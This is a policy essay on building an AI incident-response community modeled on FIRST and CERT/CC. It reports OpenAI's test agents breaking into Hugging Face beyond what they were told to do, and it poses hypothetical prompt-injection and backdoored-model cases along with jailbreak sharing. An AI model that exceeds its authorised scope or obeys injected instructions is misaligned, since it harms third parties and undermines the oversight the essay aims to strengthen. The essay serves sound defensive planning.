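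The American, British and Japanese governments each have an institute that works on the safety of advanced models. Outside evaluators include METR, Transluce and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. That makes 19 candidates. The count is rough because it omits other institutes and evaluators, and a founding group could easily leave out half the list.

| | Founders of FIRST, 1990 | Candidates for an AI community, 2026 |
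|---|---|---|
| Total | 11 | 19 |
| Companies | 0 | 13 |
| Government bodies | 9 US teams | 3 |
| Others | 2 | 3 |
| American | 10 | 11 |
| Foreign | 1 French | 6 Chinese, 1 British, 1 Japanese |

Nineteen actors are not too many to found a community, and a smaller group could start without the rest. They differ from the eleven founding teams of 1990 much more in who owns them than in how many there are. Ten of those eleven teams depended on one government for money, and none of them had anything to sell.

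The comparison is a little unfair to the AI companies, because FIRST's members were teams rather than whole organizations. NASA joined through three teams. The closest equivalent today would be the people who handle incidents inside each company. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the program of a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, lists a crisis responder from Google and the head of the Amazon team that helps cloud customers with security incidents. Founding a forum would be fairly easy if such people could join on their own authority, but their employers' lawyers would probably want to be consulted.

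### Beyond the developers

Many AI incidents happen at organizations that use models but don't develop them, and the theft from Binance may be one example. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five big American developers used between a third and a half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Everyone else used the rest, though not all of it for advanced models.

A community that admitted every interested company would soon be large. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group concerned with AI security, had more than 120 members by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A group of 120 has 7,140 pairs of members, compared with 171 in a group of 19. FIRST's task force worried about trust in a much smaller group.

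The response teams of 1990 avoided this problem by each representing a constituency. CIAC represented the whole Energy Department, so a system manager at one of the department's laboratories did not join FIRST. A hospital that uses OpenAI's models could likewise be part of OpenAI's constituency, since the company knows who its customers are and can warn them.

Downloadable models are harder to include in an incident community. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can copy the weights and run the model privately, so no one has a list of the users. One computer manufacturer had a similar but less severe problem in 1989, since it had at least sold its machines to customers. A repository such as Hugging Face or a cloud company could pass warnings to some users, but not to those who run a copy on their own computers.

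The number of very large models is also growing. The first model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The number of developers should grow more slowly, because one company can train many models. Still, a community that depends on a small group to found it is probably easier to start now than it will be in 2030.

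The founders could start with only some of the actors. The CERT Coordination Center opened to serve the research users of one network, and other communities set up their own teams later. An AI center could begin with models that developers run themselves, but it would then miss incidents caused by people who download a model and remove its safeguards, which might include some of the most serious.

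### Rivals who already share

Competing AI companies have already founded something close to a response forum. Several leading developers set up the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following May, according to the news list in the forum's *Publications*.

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to their models and dangers the models pose. The announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement would cover. DARPA and the SEI agreed on a center with a handshake after about two weeks, but unlike these companies, they were not competitors.

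The forum's director told a House subcommittee in June that the forum had six members, all party to the agreement: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The members did not include any Chinese company or SpaceXAI, which Epoch AI counts among the five largest developers.

Under the agreement, members can report three kinds of information: weaknesses in a model, people who try to break into models or manipulate them, and dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting without human control. The weaknesses include "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) explained in a May brief that a recipient may use a report only for safety and security work, such as testing its own model or preparing for an incident. This rule addresses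 companies' worry that a competitor will use a disclosed weakness in a sales pitch.

Less is known about how the members use the arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that the forum had used the agreement to develop test datasets. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI has also confirmed sharing information there about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. But the forum has not said how many reports members have shared or given an example of an attack that a shared warning stopped. The CERT Coordination Center, by contrast, could say how many incidents it had handled. The forum may have good reasons for not publishing such details, but without them outsiders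 cannot tell how often members use the channel.

Even so, the forum is good evidence that rivals can found such a community, and its members did so without waiting for a disaster on the scale of the Morris worm. They started with what is easiest to share, which is information about jailbreakers and intruders. These threaten all six companies, so each gains from a warning and loses little by giving one. Reporting a failure of its own model is harder for a company because it has to admit that its product went wrong. The agreement may well cover some failures of this kind, such as a model that breaks out of a test, but the forum's published examples of what members have shared do not include any.

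Some of the same companies now want to go further. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, and its standards would cover safety incident reporting (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Its enforcement powers were still unclear. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

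### Competition law

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that share information about a jailbreak run little legal risk, because they are not agreeing on prices or release dates. They run much more risk if they agree to delay their next models until both have fixed the problem.

On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Sam Altman of OpenAI then said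 that his company would not wait for one. The complaint cites both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk. A court may disagree, but company lawyers now have a reason to discourage people from even asking in public what the law allows.

The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration presumably suspected that large companies would use safety rules to keep out smaller ones.

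Antitrust specialists mostly dislike an exemption too. Most of the panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department could, for example, issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that a court could weigh safety against lost competition, because of a Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers. Evan Miller, a lawyer, is more optimistic. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

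Competition law is unlikely to stop companies from founding a forum that only shares information, because the Frontier Model Forum has operated under it since 2025. But it could cause trouble during an incident, whereas in 1988 a site could disconnect from the network without legal advice. Suppose two companies learn that the same trick can hijack AI agents built on either company's models, and the safest response is to switch off web browsing for a week. If one company does this alone, it may lose customers to the other. If they agree to do it together, they have jointly restricted what they sell.

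An independent center could make the same recommendation to every company and let each decide for itself, as the CERT Coordination Center did. That would probably be safer than a direct agreement between companies.

Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance rather than an exemption. The guidance would cover what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when the government might have to publish information they had given it voluntarily.

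### Trade secrets

A useful report of a model's failure may reveal how the company trained the model, what an unreleased version can do, or which customer was harmed. FIRST's founders handled confidential material by letting the source of a report decide who else could see it. An AI community could copy that rule, and the Frontier Model Forum has added limits on how shared information can be used.

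Neither rule can stop people from learning. An engineer who reads that a certain training method made a rival's model deceptive cannot forget it when designing the next model, and nobody could prove that the report had influenced the design. This is good for safety, since fewer models will have the flaw, but the company that paid for the discovery may not welcome it. Developers will probably share the prompts that caused a failure more readily than the reasons for it.

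Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to help. Four sites found the flaw in fingerd separately because people at each could read the source code or take the worm apart. If an AI model can't be downloaded, outsiders can prompt it and watch what it does, but only the developer can examine its weights and training records. Violet Turri of the SEI, the first home of the CERT Coordination Center, compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity. She wrote in the abstract of her talk for the NIST workshop that the AI records lack information about the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts.

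### Common methods

The people who would have to cooperate have much in common. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on topics such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Rival laboratories supported this work, and it gives their staff a shared vocabulary, so an engineer at one company should be able to understand a test report from another.

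People also keep their contacts when they change employers. The Google crisis responder at the NIST workshop had done similar work at Apple and Meta. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's AI law by 13 writers and five advisers, notes that one writer had since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI and another writer to California's emergency services office. These are only a few cases, most of them in policy rather than engineering. Still, FIRST's early members relied heavily on such personal links, and the founders of an AI incident community could too.

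They would find it harder to agree on what an incident is. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories to the same workshop. One is an attack on an AI system, such as the theft of a model. The other is harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction, such as help with a bioweapon, a false answer, or flattery that encourages a user's delusions. A computer security team would know how to respond to a stolen model but could do little for a deluded user.

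The companies and governments involved can disagree even about a single event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the break-in was below the threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes both decisions and recommends that the law also cover near misses.

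This disagreement over what counts as an incident matters more for reporting laws than for founding a community. FIRST's framework defined an incident very broadly, and each team decided what to tell the others. An AI community could do the same if its members knew roughly what the others wanted to hear about. Secrecy about models would be a bigger obstacle, because a common definition does not help much if only one company can investigate an incident.

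### A patch and a retrained model

The 1988 fix to fingerd limited the length of a query. Every machine running the faulty program needed the same change. Some manufacturers had to adapt it to several versions of their software, but a manager could test the result with one long query.

Suppose a company's model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends out a user's files. The behavior comes from billions of weights that training has adjusted together, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

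The company would first try to limit the damage. Robert Saul of Amazon's cloud division, another speaker at the NIST workshop, listed three options: stop an agent mid-task, go back to an earlier version of the model, or cut off a collection of documents it draws on. Any of these could disrupt other systems that depend on the model. The company could also require a user's approval before the model sends a file.

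To change the behavior itself, the company may have to retrain the model. Its staff would collect examples of hidden instructions, train the model to ignore them, and check that it had not become worse at anything else. The new version might fail much less often but still not be completely safe.

A rival could not install this repair, because the new weights would not work in a model with a different design. It could use the same examples, but it would have to do its own training and testing. It might also find that its model never had the problem, or that different pages triggered the problem.

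| | Flaw in fingerd, 1988 | Behavior of a model the developer runs | Behavior of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can correct it | Anyone with the source code | The developer | The developer, or a user able to retrain it |
| How users get the correction | Each site installs it | The developer replaces the model for everyone | Each user has to switch to a new version |
| Whether it works elsewhere | Yes, on closely related software | Probably only the examples and tests carry over | Copies of the same model can use it, other models probably cannot |

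AI developers that run their own models have a big advantage over the Unix programmers because they can replace a model for every customer at once. Berkeley's fixes had to reach thousands of machines through overworked managers. Developers of downloadable models lack this advantage because they cannot recall old copies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) discusses the need for stronger safeguards before such an "irreversible release".

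Patching ordinary software is still not easy either. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told a House hearing in June 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 flaws found with its Mythos model and that only 6 percent had been fixed, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript.

### What members could still exchange

Members could still share a good deal besides a finished repair. Suppose the company in the example sends a competitor 200 web pages that fooled its model. The competitor tests them the same day and finds that 12 also fool its own model. It blocks those, looks for similar ones, and sends back 30 new pages the first company had missed. Both companies have learned something they could use without disclosing how they train their models.

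Information about attackers would also be useful across companies. If one company closes a spy's account, the spy can open another with a competitor, and a quick warning about the spy's methods could help the competitor stop the second attempt sooner.

Protections outside the model should transfer better than retraining does. A rule that an agent must ask before sending a file works much the same way whichever model the agent uses. Some AI incidents also begin with a fault in ordinary software that several companies share, and a patch can fix that kind of fault as it did in 1988.

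This is enough to give a forum useful work. The CERT Coordination Center's staff often repeated the same basic advice, and an AI center might also spend much of its time telling people to restrict what their agents can access.

### Chinese developers

FIRST could manage with only one foreign founder, SPAN-France, because American agencies ran the networks that most of its members had to protect. An AI incident community without Chinese members would lack six of the eleven leading developers.

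The gap would be widest for downloadable models. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best of these at cyber tasks, about six or seven months behind the leading models that can't be downloaded. Cable told the June hearing that no downloadable frontier model came from the United States. If someone used a powerful downloadable model in an attack, the people who knew the model best would therefore probably be in China, and an American center might have no contacts there.

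Yet American companies would find it hard to invite Chinese firms into an exchange partly directed against them. OpenAI linked its sharing of information about distillation to a memo accusing the Chinese firm DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Meserole warned that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI, which their governments' hackers could then use against the United States. Chinese firms might be just as reluctant to describe their weaknesses to American competitors. NASA and the French scientists on its network had no comparable suspicion of each other.

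An AI incident community could still be founded without Chinese members. FIRST's foreign membership grew quickly after its founding, but mostly in Europe, so its growth is weak evidence of whether American and Chinese companies would ever join the same forum. They could start without joining one. Each company could name a person for the others to call about an attack in progress, and send the others its public warnings, without revealing trade secrets. Even this would need care, because Meserole's request for guidance suggests that American companies are unsure what export control law lets them share.

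## Who could sponsor and host a center for AI incidents

Between 1988 and 1990, a sponsor paid for a center, other teams formed around it, and the teams then founded a forum. In AI, a forum has come before a center. Six large companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but no center handles every kind of AI incident. Several organizations have built or proposed parts of one.

### The SEI's AI team

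The SEI, which still houses the CERT Coordination Center, launched an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023. The team was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Its sponsors are in the Defense and Homeland Security Departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. The team focuses on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use.

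Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, said the team would support work called for in an executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the team still operates.

AISIRT resembles an ordinary response team, but adds machine learning specialists to the usual system administrators and network engineers. It brings in outside experts when it needs them. After six months, its leaders said that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, so existing procedures were a good starting point. They also found that the complexity of AI systems made faults harder to trace, and that tools for finding flaws were not yet good enough. Lauren McIlvenny, one of the leaders, expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

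In 2026 the team gained a new source of reports, FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes it as a website where anyone can report an AI flaw or incident and choose who receives the report, such as the model's developer, a government agency or the SEI. If a report goes to the SEI, staff from AISIRT and the CERT Coordination Center review it, identify other products with the same weakness, and contact the companies that make them. They can also give the flaw a number in CVE, the international catalog of known software flaws.

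McIlvenny pointed out that a person who finds a problem in one model usually does not check whether other companies' products share it. The center did much the same kind of checking for Unix users in 1989. Neither of the university's announcements gives the number of cases AISIRT has handled, so it is hard to tell whether AISIRT is as busy as the center was in its first full year, when it handled 132 incidents.

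### A proposal to copy CERT/CC

A month before AISIRT started, two deans at Carnegie Mellon proposed a larger body, the AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT), in *Back to the future*, an opinion article for The Hill (Krishnan and Hebert, 2023). ALRT would be a federally funded research center like the SEI, modeled on the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon hosts the CERT Coordination Center, so the deans were not neutral, but they were well placed to know how it worked.

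ALRT would have cataloged AI incidents, advised people on how to respond to later ones, and told officials, companies and consumers which safety practices worked. The original center did similar work. But Krishnan and Hebert also wanted ALRT to test AI products and give the good ones a voluntary seal of approval, like the marks that safety laboratories put on electrical goods.

The seal would probably have interfered with ALRT's other work. The CERT Coordination Center could ask a manufacturer in confidence about a flaw partly because it did not grade anyone's products. A company that wanted a seal from ALRT would have a reason to hide its failures from ALRT. If a model failed after ALRT had approved it, the staff would be investigating their own mistake.

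The government did not create ALRT. The first task the article proposed was to catalog AI incidents in general, and AISIRT does part of this, but only for security.

### Guidance from NIST and CISA

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned NIST to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams, including their "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a site. On 14 May 2026, at the workshop on AI incidents, Raunak and Cihon presented the first two workstreams planned by NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One would update existing cybersecurity practice to cover attacks on AI systems. The other would recommend how to respond when people misuse an AI system or it malfunctions, particularly where national security or public safety is at risk.

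Both workstreams were still plans at that point. The workshop ended with separate discussions of the two subjects, and NIST said the workshop's results would inform later guidelines. NIST also wrote a guide for new response teams in 1991, but it ran its own team and FIRST's secretariat as well. Its current AI plans do not include a hotline.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran two exercises in 2024 in which officials and company staff rehearsed their response to an AI security incident. In January 2025 it published a playbook explaining how companies could voluntarily share information about such incidents with CISA and with one another.

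Raunak and Cihon took their working definition of an attack on AI from this playbook. It covers events that endanger, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of information on it. The definition excludes cases where a chatbot gives dangerous advice though no one has tampered with it, so the playbook is of little use to people harmed by that advice.

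### Gold Eagle

The federal government's largest effort began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others. Participation was voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, six weeks after the order, which was a little longer than DARPA had taken to set up CERT after the worm.

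The clearinghouse collects and checks reports of software flaws, many of which AI tools now find, and helps get the most urgent ones fixed. Despite its name, it does not deal mainly with failures of AI. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, and that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

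Announcing a center before working out the details is not necessarily a bad sign, since DARPA did the same. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a Gold Eagle tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

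| | Who pays | Whom it serves | What it handles | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISIRT | Sponsors in Defense and Homeland Security | Mainly defense and national security organizations | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | At work since 2023, now also reviewing FLARE-AI reports |
| ALRT | The federal government, if it had agreed | Officials, companies and consumers | AI incidents, good practice, product testing | Never created |
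| NIST and CAISI | Commerce Department | People who plan for incidents | Guidance on attacks, misuse and malfunction | Two workstreams planned in May |
| CISA's playbook | Homeland Security | Companies and agencies that use or supply AI | Voluntary sharing about attacks on AI | Published in 2025, after two exercises |
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury and other departments | Federal agencies and private industry | Software flaws, including those AI finds | Taking reports since July |

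### Reports that the law requires

Reporting to the CERT Coordination Center was voluntary. A university that kept quiet about a break-in in 1989 went without the center's help but broke no law. Some AI developers are now legally required to report incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). The law is mainly about catastrophic risks, on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

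The report can be brief. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. Members of the public can file reports too. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

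New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. The European Union's AI Act also requires some developers to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement to report such incidents, and the arrangements in Trump's June order are voluntary.

The break-in at Hugging Face tested these rules within seven months. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems entirely by itself. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of an internal test, but not to break into another company.

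California considered the incident to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thought Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

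### Whether compulsion makes companies less candid

Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. The case partly supports their argument. OpenAI publicly explained what its models had done, but only after the victim had noticed the attack and announced it. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, outsiders might never have heard about the attack.

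*Trust but Verify*, a report on California's SB 53 by Scott Singer and 12 co-writers, gives another reason to make reporting compulsory. Governments do not yet know enough about AI risks to write good detailed rules, but they may do harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them hand over evidence, which lawmakers can use later. Voluntary reports are less useful for this because the companies with the most to hide can opt out. Most incidents of harm from AI already go unreported, according to slides by MIT researchers at the NIST workshop.

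But a company that admits to a failure may be giving evidence against itself. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face attack, then subpoenaed the company. A federal investigation of OpenAI and other developers was also reportedly likely to escalate. A lawyer at any AI company could conclude that saying as little as possible is safer.

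That harm is real, but mandatory reporting did not cause it in this case. The state had said OpenAI did not need to report the incident, and the investigation came anyway. A public voluntary disclosure can be just as dangerous for a company as a mandatory report. A confidential channel would help companies more than having no mandate, provided investigators could not simply demand its records.

The Frontier Model Forum warned the NIST workshop that if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will be careful about what they say there or will not join. The forum itself stays out of mandatory reporting.

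Mandatory reports are also a poor substitute for a response team. Fifteen days is a reasonable time to find out what went wrong, but the people who stopped the Morris worm finished in two. Officials could learn from a short and plain statement that a model had escaped from a test, but another developer would need far more detail to check whether its own model could do the same. Companies can therefore comply fully with such a law and still learn nothing from one another.

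In her abstract for the NIST workshop, Violet Turri of the SEI recommended both a federal database with mandatory disclosure and systems for submitting reports in confidence. This seems sensible if different people run the two. The staff who help a company during an emergency need to hear things the company would not put in a legal filing, and they will hear less if the company thinks they work for the regulator.

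### Extending the existing teams

A new center could be added to the existing cybersecurity teams, which many responders favor, or set up as a separate body. Robert Saul of Amazon told the workshop that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline". He thinks teams need to list their AI systems, decide in advance which records to keep, and include machine learning engineers in their exercises.

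FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, also wants to bring AI companies into the existing system. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*, he said he would rather have them "inside that tent" than outside producing information that makes responders' lives harder. He expected Anthropic and OpenAI to gain the right to issue CVE numbers by the end of 2026. FIRST hosts VulnCon, an annual conference on software flaws, where people from these companies can meet the responders affected by their work.

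Gibson mainly argues against fragmentation. He was relieved when the European Union's cybersecurity agency joined the CVE program, because he had feared it would build a rival system and leave everyone to track two sets of vulnerability identifiers. A separate AI body with its own catalog could create the same problem. But Gibson was talking about using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, and he did not discuss what FIRST's members should do about a model that misbehaves.

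The first argument for a separate body is that few AI incidents involve an attack. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, described a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95 percent of which had no attacker. Attacks and deliberate misuse probably make up a larger share now, because criminals have since taken up AI in large numbers. Even so, a center whose staff knew only about intruders would have had nothing to do in most of the 169 cases.

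Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity rejected both the view that AI needs nothing new and the view that responders should start over. The usual stages of a response still apply, he argued, but each has a weak point when the system is an AI agent:

- The first sign of trouble may be in the model's reasoning, where ordinary monitoring does not look.
- Disconnecting a machine may not be enough, so responders have to take away the agent's permissions.
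- A repair has to come with evidence for the people who oversee the system, as well as a patch.
- Investigators may be unable to reproduce what the agent did unless someone recorded its exact setup beforehand.

A security team could learn all of this, which is a good reason to train the existing teams. But it all concerns attacks, so it is less useful for deciding who should deal with a failure that nobody intended.

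### An attack on an AI system

Suppose an insurance company uses a downloaded model to sort claims. An intruder breaks into the server and replaces the model with a copy altered to approve any claim containing a certain phrase. An accountant notices odd payments.

The company's security team takes the model out of service and finds that the file doesn't match the developer's original. The team then finds that the intruder got in through a flaw in the program that runs the model, and reports the flaw to the SEI through FLARE-AI. SEI staff discover that four other products include the same program. They ask the program's makers for a fix and, when it is ready, publish an advisory that response teams in FIRST pass on to their own users.

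Almost all of this is ordinary security work, except for finding out what the doctored copy does, which the company needs to know to decide which past claims to check again. James Perry, head of incident response at CrowdStrike, warned the workshop that activity on AI systems often goes unlogged, so there may be no record of the claims the model processed. AISIRT has machine learning specialists who could help. A separate AI body would need the same specialists, and would also have to rebuild the center's contacts with software makers and FIRST's contacts with users.

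### A malfunction with no attacker

Suppose a developer updates its model, and an assistant that clinics have built on it starts to recommend excessive doses of a children's medicine. A pharmacist catches one such dose, and the clinic's security team looks for an intruder, finds none and closes the case.

The pharmacist can still fill in the FLARE-AI form. The SEI's staff can send the report to the developer, but they are not well placed to judge whether the dose is wrong, and there is no faulty line of code to look up in other products. Somebody has to confirm the error, ask the old and new versions of the model similar questions, and find out whether other clinics have had the same problem. Somebody also has to persuade the developer to bring back the old version while it investigates. SB 53 may not require the developer to report anything unless the harm is very great.

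A medical regulator could do some of this, but it would see only the medical errors. The same update might also have made the model worse at engineering calculations. A body that received reports from many fields would have a better chance of tracing all the errors to one update.

A center for AI incidents could not employ experts in every subject, from pharmacy to engineering, but a team handling AI malfunctions could rely on outside specialists, as the CERT Coordination Center did. The team's own staff would need to know how to test models and whom to call at each developer.

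The two cases suggest extending an existing organization to handle attacks and creating a new one for malfunctions, but a real incident may be both. July's break-in was an attack to Hugging Face and a malfunction to OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out by itself, but days passed before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. A center with a contact at every developer could have asked all of them on the first day whether they were running a hacking test. If separate organizations handled attacks and malfunctions, Hugging Face would have called the one for attacks, and the useful contacts might have been at the other. A new malfunction team should therefore share a phone number, and preferably an office, with the security responders.

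### Finding a host and a sponsor

The SEI would be the quickest place to set up such a team because it already receives FLARE-AI reports and houses both AISIRT and the CERT Coordination Center. NIST could organize meetings and write guidance, as it did for FIRST, and CAISI's second workstream already covers malfunctions. CISA and the Treasury have a reporting tool in Gold Eagle, but they built it for software flaws.

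A sponsor is harder to find. DARPA had reason to pay for the first center because it depended on the network. AISIRT's sponsors have a similar interest in protecting military AI. They have much less reason to pay for investigating a clinic's dosing errors, and the June executive order did not assign that job to anyone.

AI developers could easily afford to fund a center, since the early response teams had only a handful of staff. But a team funded by developers might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed one of them, and the pharmacist might suspect this. Subscriptions from hospitals, banks and other users would make the center more independent, as subscriptions have for AUSCERT, although AUSCERT's founders had to open it before they could persuade organizations to subscribe.

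Government money has its own risks. The CVE program depends on US funding, which was about to run out according to a memo that became public in 2025. CISA officials have since told Gibson that the program is well funded and will stay so, but he would still like it to have more than one funder.
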